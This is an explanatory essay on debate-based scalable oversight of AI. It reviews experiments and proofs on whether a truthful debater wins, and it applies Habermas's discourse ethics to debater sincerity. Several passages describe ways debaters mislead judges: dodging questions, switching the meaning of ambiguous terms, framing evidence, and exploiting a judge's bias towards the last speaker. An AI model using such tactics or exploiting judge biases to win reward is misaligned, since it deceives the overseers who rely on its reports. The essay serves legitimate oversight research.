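# When debate between AI systems leads a judge to the truth

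## How debate-based oversight works and what counts as a truthful verdict

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Debate is one of several methods of scalable oversight, in which a weaker overseer supervises a more capable system.

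The need for debate-based oversight arises from the way companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works as long as the people can tell a good answer from a bad one. For some tasks, such as classifying an image, they can also show a system what to do. They can't perform a backflip in a robot's body, but they can recognize a good one. They can neither write nor check a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics they have never studied. Raters in that position can only reward what looks right, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that their model then learns to sound truthful without necessarily being so.

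A second AI system could look for mistakes in the first one's answer. But its criticism may also be wrong and just as hard to check, and so may any criticism of that criticism. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until they reach a point small enough for the judge to settle.

### One debate, step by step

In the main runs of the experiments by Michael and colleagues, people stood in for AI debaters. Each question is about a long science-fiction story and has two possible answers, one of them true. Only the debaters have read the story, a set-up known as information asymmetry. Each debater is randomly assigned a different answer to defend. The judge first records how probable each answer seems. The debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's, after which the judge and debaters take turns. A debater gets 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verbatim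 quotation from the story, and the software highlights genuine quotations so that the judge knows they are real. After each round, the judge gives new probabilities and either stops or accepts a small penalty to hear more.

Each debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability that the judge puts on its answer. If the judge stops at 75 per cent for answer A, the debater defending A scores about −0.42 and the other scores −2. When the debaters are AI systems, the score is used as a training reward. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same research programme, Bowman (2023) gives an example with the same 75 per cent, in which debater A gets a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one, and over many debates both learn to produce the arguments that win.

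In the 2018 proposal the game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward. Two debaters with a shared interest could agree on statements that are consistent with each other but all false, and neither would have a reason to point this out. (The logarithmic scores above do not add up to a constant, but any shift in the judge's probability still helps one debater at the other's expense.) However, a debater who is losing a win-or-lose game has reason to take risks, possibly by misleading the judge, much as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight. Irving and colleagues suggest that graded scores might discourage this, though they would make the judge's task harder.

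In the original game, each debater picked its own answer, both could pick the same one, and neither had to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, so one debater defends the true answer and the other a false one. Many papers call the debater defending the true answer the honest debater, but "correct side" is a safer name, since a debater can defend the true answer without believing it. At Bowman's talk, an audience member objected that people who want the truth seldom ask anyone to argue against their own beliefs, and suggested peer review as a better model. Bowman replied that peer review works because we trust people to believe what they choose to argue for. We cannot assume that with language models, so the situation is more like a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

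### The premise

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge sees nothing, and each debater may reveal a single pixel. Alice, who is telling the truth, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed that the animal is a dog, so he says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to another claim about the picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues built a website for this game and found it extremely difficult to lie when the debaters knew how to play, but they played only informally and reported no figures.

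The judge in such a game sees only the one line of argument that the two debaters choose to contest, not all the evidence. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur cannot assess a professional's move but can count the score once two professionals have finished the game. They prove a theorem along these lines for idealised judges and perfect debaters, but treat the premise as an empirical question. If it holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy).

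The premise could fail if one debater is so much stronger that its lies go unanswered, which is why the proposal has a model debate a copy of itself. It could also fail if the judge believes a falsehood from the start and no reply changes the judge's mind.

### The image experiment of 2018

Language models were still too weak to hold a useful debate in 2018, so the paper's one formal experiment instead used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when given six such pixels and 48.2 per cent when given four.

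The debaters saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each in the six-pixel game. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge then scored higher. The debaters were not trained. Instead, a search program with full access to the judge chose each move after running 10,000 simulated continuations, which brings play close to the best possible.

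The correct side won on 88.9 per cent of images with six pixels and on 85.2 per cent with four. The false side played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and took the image if it won any of them, so the judge did not do better merely because it had two digits to choose from instead of ten. Requiring the false side to name its digit in advance made a large difference, because it gave the correct side a definite claim to refute. In a variant without this requirement, where any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the false side, the correct side's share fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

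This experiment is weak evidence about debate in general. The debaters could not lie about the pixels, the judge was a fixed program, and the debaters' advantage over it was in what they could see. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they were replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and debate may work differently with those two kinds of advantage. Years later, Irving raised the same issue about experiments with language models, asking in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* in what respect the debaters know more than the judge.

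### Correct verdicts, winning strategies and sincere debaters

The "honest" player in the image game was honest only in the sense that the program gave it the true digit. Writing on debate often conflates three claims: that the verdict is correct, that arguing for the truth is the winning strategy, and that the debater is sincere. A sincere debater argues for what it believes and means its arguments as reasons, not only as moves to win. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that a debater is lying only if it thinks its claim is false. A debater that defends a wrong answer in good faith is not lying, and might well argue as effectively as its opponent.

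Suppose the question is whether an old bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry, and in fact it cannot. The judge always sides with whoever speaks last. The debater defending "no" happens to speak last, though it thinks the bridge can carry the lorry. The verdict is correct, but defending the true answer gives a debater no advantage with this judge, and the winner did not believe its own case.

Suppose instead that the judge is careful and the true answer wins nine debates out of ten. Arguing for the truth is then the winning strategy. Both debaters care only about the score, but in this debate the "no" side forgets to mention a corroded cable and loses.

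Then go back to the judge who favours the last speaker, and give the "no" side to a debater that has found the corrosion and wants the judge to understand it. The opponent speaks last. The debater is sincere, the verdict is wrong, and honesty still brings no advantage. (The bias is less contrived than it looks: Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that who had the last word can affect how language models behave.)

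A sincere debater can be wrong about the bridge. Sincerity also differs from rule compliance, which means following the protocol's explicit rules about turns, length and accurate quotation, whatever the debater's aim. Software can check most of these rules, but it is much harder to check whether a debater means what it writes. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas counted sincerity among the conditions of genuine argument, whereas debaters in the 2018 game are only asked to try to win, in the hope that honesty will follow.

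### Accuracy and its baselines

Most experiments report the judge's accuracy, the share of questions on which the verdict is correct. This figure means little unless we know what the judge would have scored without the debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people to judge debates between language models about stories the people had not read. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time. That is close to the 88.9 per cent in the image game, but guessing would score 50 per cent on these two-answer questions and only 10 per cent on the digits.

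One baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers alone. People in the study by Khan and colleagues were right 60 per cent of the time that way, and debate raised accuracy by 28 points. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges reached a lower final accuracy, 57.6 per cent, after debates about scientific and technological discoveries, but they had started at 41.3 per cent.

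Direct answering is too weak a baseline under information asymmetry, because a judge who reads a debate also sees quotations from the hidden text, which might help even without any argument. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer, wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round of consultancy could contain as much argument and quotation as a round of debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater cannot check what a single unreliable expert says. In the study by Khan and colleagues, debate's advantage shrinks to 10 percentage points when compared with consultancy, since human judges got 78 per cent of the consultancy sessions right.

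Even that comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it is. A judge who accepts nine in ten of the consultant's answers, true or false, is right in 90 per cent of the sessions where the consultant is correct and 10 per cent of the others. If the two kinds of session are equally common, that averages 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. They also ran "open" consultancy, where the consultant picks its own answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer the open form because it does not handicap the consultant by making it defend an answer it would never have endorsed. But when models choose their own answers, most of the answers may be right, and a judge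 can then score well by approving everything. If three in four answers are correct, that judge is 75 per cent accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure that gives equal weight to performance on correct and on incorrect answers.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, go further and reject judge accuracy as the yardstick for alignment. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose sides on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so OpenTrust would score very well while providing no oversight whatever. They propose to measure the agent score difference:

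ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the AI system's answer when the system argues for the true answer, and p(false) is the probability when it argues for the false one. These come from two separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29, and the system does better by telling the truth. OpenTrust scores zero, because the judge believes the system either way. In a debate between identical debaters who write simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater we call the agent, so the measure amounts to a form of judge accuracy. Judge accuracy is therefore some evidence of whether the truth wins in debates of that kind, but not in consultancy.

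### One decision or a training signal

When a person reads a debate to make a single decision and acts on the verdict, all that matters is whether that verdict is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws a parallel between a judge in consultancy and anyone who asks one chatbot for advice and questions it before deciding. A judge can also decline to decide. Bowman would accept many debates that end at 50–50 if the confident verdicts are reliably right.

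Irving and colleagues mainly wanted debate to provide a training signal. The verdicts serve as rewards over many debates, and the model learns whatever wins on average. An occasional wrong verdict does limited damage, but the model can learn to exploit a consistent bias in the judge. Elasky and colleagues note that the direction of the errors also matters, because approving a wrong answer rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. After training, the model can state its answer without a debate.

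This use requires more than a good judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer would have to show: that training has come close to an equilibrium of the game, that the system is mostly honest at that point, that it stays honest after release, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Most experiments test none of this directly. Kenton and colleagues measured verdicts on debates between models they had not trained to debate, and offer the results as a proxy for how well debate would work as a training signal.

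Some researchers have since trained models on debate itself, with a weaker judge supervising a stronger model, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production.

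## What discourse ethics requires of people who argue

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) argued that people who try to convince one another with reasons assume, among other things, that they are all sincere. His theory, discourse ethics, is therefore a natural place to look for an argument that debaters must mean what they say as well as follow the rules.

The theory starts by distinguishing two ways of using speech. In communicative action, a speaker tries to reach an understanding that the hearer accepts for reasons. In strategic action, the speaker tries to get a desired effect from the hearer, and reasons are one means among others. Suppose a surveyor wants the town council to close the old bridge. She can present her corrosion readings, answer questions about them and accept that the council may not agree. Or she can mention that the mayor's daughter cycles across every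 morning, because she knows this will work. The remark may be true, but it is strategic because she is using it to get the bridge closed, not to reach an understanding with the council.

A speaker can want something from the hearer without speaking strategically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, a later definition of communicative action works better than Habermas's earlier one, which was too strong because it required everyone to aim only at understanding. Under the later definition, speakers may have further goals if they pursue them through an understanding already reached. So the surveyor may want the bridge closed, and a debater may want to win, as long as it wants to win by getting the judge to see why its answer is right.

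Something like the remark about the mayor's daughter can also happen in AI debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can produce the right verdict and keep each statement accurate without controlling what else the transcript conveys. A debater can still choose a framing that steers how the judge interprets the evidence or influences later decisions.

Habermas also argued that strategic speech is parasitic on communicative speech, since a manipulator usually succeeds only if the hearer believes the conversation is honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most commentators think this argument fails, partly because Habermas redefined its technical terms in a way that assumes the conclusion. The comparison with AI debate depends only on the distinction between strategic and communicative speech, which some of these commentators still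 accept.

### Three claims in every assertion

According to Habermas, anyone who says something to another person makes three claims at once, which he calls validity claims: that it is true, that it is right to say it in the circumstances, and that the speaker means it. Suppose the surveyor tells the council, "You must close the bridge, because the main cable has corroded." One councillor may deny that the cable has corroded. Another may reply that a surveyor has no business giving orders to a council. A third may suspect that she doesn't believe it herself and wants to bring business to her brother's ferry. By speaking, she has implicitly promised to back up all three claims if somebody asks. If a quick answer doesn't settle a challenge, the speakers stop acting on the claim and start arguing about it. Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for this kind of argument.

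The surveyor has to back up the three claims in different ways. She can produce her readings to show that the cable has corroded, and the terms of her appointment to show that she may advise the council. Telling the council how sincere she is would prove very little. Monti (2026) explains in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that speakers back up a claim to sincerity by acting consistently with the states of mind they profess. The council might notice that the surveyor no longer drives over the bridge. A judge who has only the transcript of a debate can't observe anything like this.

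Critics dispute that there are exactly three claims. Dorschel objects that a hearer can also reject an utterance for its volume or style. Heath suggests that only the claim to truth may be part of what an utterance means. If Heath is right, a judge could understand and assess the sentence about the cable without deciding whether the speaker believes it, and debate depends on judges being able to do this.

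### The rules of argument

Habermas (1990) borrowed the rules of discourse in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. He offered them as examples and never drew up a complete list. *The Rationality of Legal Discourse in Habermas's Discourse Theory* (Feteris, 2003) groups them into Habermas's three levels. The rules of logic concern consistency. The rules of procedure, which include sincerity, make argument "a search for truth organized in the form of a competition". The remaining rules protect the discussion against repression and inequality.

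Habermas evidently did not object to competition as such, since *Communicative Ethics* (Habermas, 1998) again describes argument as a "cooperative competition for the better argument". It names the four most important features of argument: nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be left out, all participants have an equal chance to contribute, they mean what they say, and only the force of the better reasons moves them to say yes or no. Habermas adds that these are duties within argument, not moral duties, so someone who argues insincerely has broken a rule of argument but has not necessarily done something morally wrong.

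Habermas tests whether arguers presuppose these rules by looking for a performative contradiction, a conflict between what someone says and what they have to assume in order to say it. The standard example is "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Both halves can be true together, but a speaker who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does. If a speaker who denies a rule of argument ends up in the same kind of conflict, then arguers presuppose that rule.

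Habermas came to think that the test identifies such rules without justifying them. His colleague Karl-Otto Apel, however, developed it into a doctrine of definitive justification, as *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* explains. The test shows only that people who argue cannot openly disown sincerity. Liars don't disown it, and Monti notes that lies work because hearers expect speakers to be truthful. The test therefore shows that a speaker must present herself as sincere, which she can do while lying.

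### An AI debate held against the rules

No published work seems to apply discourse ethics to debate-based oversight. *From What to How* (2019) reviews tools for developing AI ethically and describes them as a pragmatic version of Habermas's discourse ethics. Monti writes about chatbots as conversation partners and notes that Habermas never engaged systematically with generative AI. The comparison in the table is therefore an inference, made by applying the rules Habermas adopted to a debate in which experimenters assign the sides.

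| Rule | What an outsider can check from the transcript | Debate with assigned sides |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers do not contradict themselves | Any contradiction within the debate | Both debaters can comply, and each gains by exposing the other's contradictions |
| Speakers treat relevantly similar cases alike | Only the cases that come up | The opponent can raise a parallel case |
| Speakers use the same words with the same meanings | Most shifts of meaning, especially if someone asks for a definition | A debater may profit from an ambiguity, but the opponent can point it out |
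| Speakers assert only what they believe | Almost nothing, since this concerns the speaker's attitude | Usually at least one debater breaks the rule |
| Anyone who disputes something not under discussion gives a reason for doing so | Whether the speaker gives a reason | Length limits discourage digressions, but nobody has to explain one |
| Everyone able to speak and act may take part | Who spoke, but not whom the protocol shuts out | Only two debaters and a judge take part |
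| Everyone may question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs | Whether speakers did so, but not whether they were free to | Debaters may do so within their turns, though a debater that concedes will probably lose |
| No internal or external coercion prevents speakers from using these rights | Very little, since threats and rewards lie outside the transcript | A debater in training pays for changing its mind |

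Assigning sides in a debate conflicts most clearly with the rule that speakers assert only what they believe. If a model that believes answer A debates a copy of itself with the same information, the copy assigned to defend B asserts something it does not believe. If the model has no opinion, neither copy believes what it asserts. In both cases at least one copy breaks the rule, unless being assigned a side changes what a copy believes. This is true even if the model is honest in other settings. The original 2018 game did not force either debater to break the rule, because debaters chose their own answers.

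A defender of debate can reply that the breach deceives nobody. The judge knows that somebody assigned the sides, and so treats "the bridge is safe" more as a hypothesis that the debater has to make the best case for than as a report of what the debater thinks. Habermas's own account allows this, since he describes arguers as taking a hypothetical attitude to the contested claim.

I think this reply works for the answer that a debater defends, but not for everything it says along the way.

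When a debater says that the inspection report mentions 4 millimetres of rust, a judge who cannot see the report must either trust the debater or find another way to check. The highlighted quotations in the experiments by Michael and colleagues are one way. The debaters' sincerity matters less as the judge can check more of what they say.

The reward also conflicts with the rules in another way. In discourse, each participant can be convinced by the others, and their agreement is a sign that the reasons were good. Debaters with assigned sides keep disagreeing however good the reasons are, because if they agreed, one of them would lose. Only the judge is free to change sides, so whether the debate leads to the truth depends on how well the judge responds to reasons.

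Allowing only two debaters can also hide the truth. If the bridge can carry the lorry only at walking pace, neither "yes" nor "no" is quite right, and no third debater can say so. Limits on turns and length are less of a problem, because Habermas accepted that real discussions have limited time and need organising, and he distinguished the rules of discourse from the conventions that help people to approximate them. Debate does rather well on equal opportunity, since both debaters get the same number of turns of the same length.

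### Norms, facts and agreement

Habermas developed these rules mainly to explain how people can justify moral norms, and he connects them to that purpose with two principles. The discourse principle (D) holds that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, a discussion of what people should do. The principle of universalization (U) specifies what they would have to agree to. A norm is valid when everyone could jointly and freely accept how each person's interests and values would foreseeably be affected if everyone followed it.

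Suppose a village has to decide who may draw water from its only well during a drought. By these principles, the villagers have to hear from the farmer whose cattle are dying and the family with a newborn baby, and cannot leave the question to one wise neighbour who imagines what the others need. Any of the villagers may come to see their own needs differently. Habermas hoped to derive U from the rules of argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither his followers nor his critics think the derivation succeeds, with one possible exception. He later presented U as a hypothesis.

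Most debates in the experiments are about facts, and facts such as the strength of a cable do not depend on anyone's consent. Habermas himself held that agreement reached through discourse helps to make a norm valid but only indicates that a factual claim is true. The principles matter more when debaters argue about what to do, and Irving and colleagues intended debate for proposed actions as well as for questions. In that case a single judge's verdict cannot replace the agreement of the people affected, however well the debaters argue. Alexy (1988) is more lenient in *Problems of Discourse Theory*. He thinks that one person can approximate a discussion among many by working through the arguments alone, though with considerable uncertainty about how the others would interpret their interests. Two copies of one model arguing about the well would be closer to this solitary reasoning than to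 a discussion among the villagers.

Habermas once defined truth as the consensus that speakers would reach under ideal conditions, but he later gave up this definition. He already insists in *Communicative Ethics* that a factual statement may be false however well people have justified it. Anyone who asserts it is obliged to defend it against all future objections, and one of these may succeed. Sincere people who follow every rule can therefore still agree on something false. Discourse ethics gives a reason to think that sincerity belongs to genuine argument, but it doesn't guarantee that sincere debaters will lead a judge to the truth.

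Alexy's version offers no such guarantee either. He judges a norm correct if it can survive the procedure, not if everyone agrees on it, and even an endless discussion under ideal conditions might leave some participants supporting a norm and others rejecting it. Alexy would then call both positions correct relative to the procedure, since he doubts that every practical question has exactly one right answer. That would be an odd result for the bridge, which either holds or collapses, and he leaves open how far his account applies to factual truth.

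He does identify an assumption that matters for debate, which is that following formal rules leads to correct results only if the participants can generally tell good reasons from bad ones. The rules may help to develop this ability, but they cannot replace it. The claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie needs a similar assumption about the judge, because a refutation achieves nothing if the judge cannot recognise it.

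### Advocates in court

Lawyers pose a problem for the view that reasoned argument requires sincerity. A defence lawyer argues for acquittal whatever she privately believes, yet a trial is supposed to reach its decision through reasoned argument. Alexy still regards legal argument as a special case of practical discourse. In his view, the general rules of discourse are too weak to produce a single decision, so the law adds its own rules and forms of argument.

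Habermas rejected this thesis. Feteris reports his objection that Alexy had taken the additional rules from legal practice without showing how to justify them, which he said put the rightness of legal decisions in doubt. He was not objecting that lawyers are insincere. For Habermas, law is not a branch of morality. Moral and legal argument both fall under the discourse principle, but a legal decision also has to fit the existing law and be made in time.

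Habermas's account allows parties in court to treat the law strategically within limits set by codes of procedure. These codes also restrict the argument by tying it to valid law, limiting its subjects, dividing the burden of proof, assigning roles and setting time limits. Impartiality depends on the neutral judge, the duty to hear both sides, the rules on the burden of proof and the judge's obligation to give reasons, rather than on the lawyers' convictions. This suggests that Habermas would not condemn AI debate merely because the debaters want to win.

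A debate has some of these protections, including fixed roles, time limits and a hearing for both sides. But its judge may be biased, for example towards whoever speaks last, and the basic protocol does not oblige the judge to justify the verdict. Lawyers in most legal systems also may not knowingly present false evidence, even when they argue for a conclusion they doubt. This is a weaker demand than sincerity but a stronger one than taking turns and quoting accurately. None of this tells us how often courts get the facts right, since Habermas was explaining what makes their decisions legitimate. (Economists have modelled what opposed advocates reveal to a judge, which is a separate kind of evidence.)

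Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument by the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, divides the requirements differently. Its rules for a critical discussion govern what the parties do. For example, someone who advances a standpoint must defend it when asked. Separate "higher-order" conditions require that the parties have the right attitude and that their circumstances let them argue freely. A critic can therefore object to an evasive answer without knowing why the speaker was evasive.

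Feteris, who works in this tradition, treats legal procedures as extra rules for situations in which the higher-order conditions do not hold. The designers of debate similarly expect the right attitude to be missing and try to make up for it with procedure. However, pragma-dialectics is a theory of how to resolve disagreements reasonably, and two parties can resolve a disagreement in favour of the wrong answer. Feteris also leaves it to research to establish whether legal procedures in fact promote an impartial resolution.

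Some researchers would rather change the AI systems' goal. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces assigned sides with a protocol based on mediation, in which the systems work to verify the disputed point rather than persuade the judge. The paper argues that this is structurally safer, because a liar in a debate can win by being more convincing than its truthful opponent. Mediation is also closer to communicative action than debate is. But the paper concedes that both protocols are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model. Such a model can agree to cooperate when a mediator asks and still try to deceive.

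### Whether a language model can be sincere

All of this assumes that a language model could be sincere, which Monti denies. Habermas's three validity claims connect a speaker with the objective world, with other people and with the speaker's own inner life. Monti argues that a language model has none of these connections, because its statements about the world derive statistically from texts that people wrote, it does not live among the people it talks to, and it has no inner states for its expressions of feeling to match. He concludes that language models produce communicative performances without being communicative agents.

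Monti's other argument is about self-direction. A communicative agent can question the rules it acts on and revise them in response to reasons. If developers ban certain words, Monti says, a chatbot cannot use them, and it cannot contest the ban and change it. An assigned side in a debate would be the same kind of restriction, though he does not discuss debate. He thinks systems that explain their outputs, for instance by showing which training sources mattered most, could bring the exchange closer to reasoned dialogue without making it reciprocal. In an earlier article, *AI Enters Public Discourse*, Monti (2024) concluded that the people who develop, use and spread these systems share responsibility for verifying what the systems claim.

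In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard (2024) objects to settling such questions by looking at how a system works. That method succeeded with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with about 200 lines of code. ELIZA looked for words such as "mother" and replied with a stock sentence, so anyone who read the code could see that it understood nothing. Nobody can read a large neural network this way. A model trained to predict text may also have other aims, because inferring what writers intend might help it predict what they will write. Bonard claims only that analysing the algorithm cannot rule this out, not that it has happened. He proposes to specify the mental abilities sufficient for human communication, find experiments that test for them, and count human-like results as evidence.

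However, the two philosophers mean different things by communication. Bonard follows Paul Grice, who held that to communicate something is to make one's intention to communicate it openly recognisable. In one of his examples, a man called Ludo looks a detective in the eye and throws Merel's handkerchief down at the scene of a murder. Ludo has communicated that Merel is the murderer, even if he knows she is innocent. A model could therefore pass Bonard's tests and still be insincere. It could also pass them without sharing a form of life with its users, which Monti considers essential.

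Bonard's objection is weaker against Monti's claim that models do not share our form of life than against his claim that they have no inner states, which a description of how models learn does not establish. But a judge trying to find out whether a bridge will hold may not need a debater that is sincere in Habermas's full sense. Researchers can test the narrower question of whether the debater defends the answer it would give if nobody had assigned it a side, without first deciding whether a language model is a communicative agent.

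## Proofs that the correct side can win

Computer scientists have studied debate by writing down the rules, including how the judge picks a winner, and trying to prove that the side with the true answer can win whatever its opponent does. The proofs don't depend on what the debaters mean. Many use an old method for settling a large disagreement, which is to keep halving it until a small one remains.

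### One invoice out of 1,024

Suppose a town council paid 1,024 invoices last year totalling £500,000, and Alice claims the total was £500,100. Bob has read every invoice and knows she is wrong. The judge has time to read only one.

The rules require Alice to split her total into one figure for the first 512 invoices and another for the last 512, and the judge checks that the two add up to £500,100. The true figures add up to £500,000, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Suppose she gives £250,040 for the first half, which is right, and £250,060 for the second half, which really came to £249,960. Bob points to the second half. Alice then has to split £250,060 between two groups of 256 invoices. At least one of her new figures is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. After ten splits, a single invoice is left, and Alice has claimed that it was for £730. The judge reads it and finds that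 it was for £630.

The judge has done ten additions and read one invoice instead of 1,024. A million invoices would take only twenty splits, because doubling the number of invoices adds one split. If Alice had claimed the true total, she could have given true figures in every round, and Bob would have had no wrong half to point to. But the method depends on Bob knowing which half is wrong in each round.

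Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. There are about 10³⁰ numbers with up to 100 binary digits, far too many to test one by one. Alice and Bob need about 100 splits to find a single number they disagree about, and the judge then tests whether that number is prime.

### The theorem of 2018

Irving and colleagues also proved a much more general result. Their judge is a computer program instead of a person, and it runs in polynomial time. This means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a practical amount of work.

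What such a judge can settle depends on how much help it gets. On its own, it can settle the problems in a class called P. If a single debater hands it a solution to check, such as a completed sudoku, it can settle the problems in a class called NP. In a debate of two turns, Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and the judge H decides. Alice can win on question q exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

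Alice wins under optimal play if there is a statement x for which the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "whatever" to this condition. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can be written in this alternating form. Problems in PSPACE include finding the best move in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and working out the result of a simulation that runs for an exponential number of steps.

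The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge's program makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect any practical learning algorithm to solve all of PSPACE. But the results give them reason to hope that the judge's weakness need not limit what debate can settle.

### Trials with people at OpenAI

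In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried to make debate work with human debaters and judges, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* (2020). Most of the questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer within ten minutes more than 90 per cent of the time. In free-form debates, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question did not reliably pick the right answer.

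The debater with the wrong answer dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the conversation away from the weak points in its argument. The team therefore introduced a structure similar to that of the invoice debate. Each debater supports its answer with a few smaller claims, the other objects to some of them, and the next round covers only one of the objections.

This structure also made it more obvious that debaters could exploit ambiguous terms. In a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The debater could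 switch between the two meanings depending on which step its opponent attacked, and the opponent had too few words to explain the trick.

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to the later arguments, so it can't tailor its definition of "the iceberg" to the current round. If its answers are consistent, the questioner can tell which step to attack. Otherwise, the questioner can show the judge the contradiction. Because people can't be copied, human debaters had to imitate this by going back to an earlier round and replaying the debate when an answer was surprising.

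In theory, cross-examination also extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to check. Without cross-examination, debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could search all possible debates using only enough memory to hold one transcript.

The team also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so that they could look for a lie instead of weighing two whole arguments. Barnes and colleagues argue that this assumption does no harm even if it is false, because optimal play is honest if a perfectly honest debater beats every dishonest strategy. They were less sure about training, where a judge who rewards only perfect honesty may give a very dishonest debater no reason to become slightly more honest.

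The team gave up its early plans for statistical comparisons and mostly ran debates internally to look for failures. Its trials are therefore better evidence of how debates go wrong than of how often they do.

### A mistake that neither side can find

The worst failure came when Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water further. She believed that, without friction, they must squirt equally far, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the wrong side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts further. She was fairly sure this argument contained a mistake, but she couldn't find it.

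The invoice debate fails in the same way if Bob has not read the invoices. Suppose a clerk has copied the 1,024 amounts into a ledger and made exactly one mistake, so the ledger adds up to £500,100. Alice and Bob know from the bank that the council spent £500,000. They know the ledger contains a mistake, but neither knows where. The invoices are in an archive, and the judge can send for one.

Alice defends £500,100. In each round she adds up the ledger's figures for each half, and one half contains the mistake. Bob can only guess which, and he has to guess right ten times in a row, so his chance of leading the judge to the mistake is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the judge sends for an invoice, finds that it matches Alice's figure and wrongly decides for her.

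Bob could show the judge the bank statement, but Alice can reply that the bank must have made a mistake somewhere too. The judge also can't side with Bob whenever he insists that there is a mistake he can't find, because Bob could insist on the same thing to win even if the ledger were perfect.

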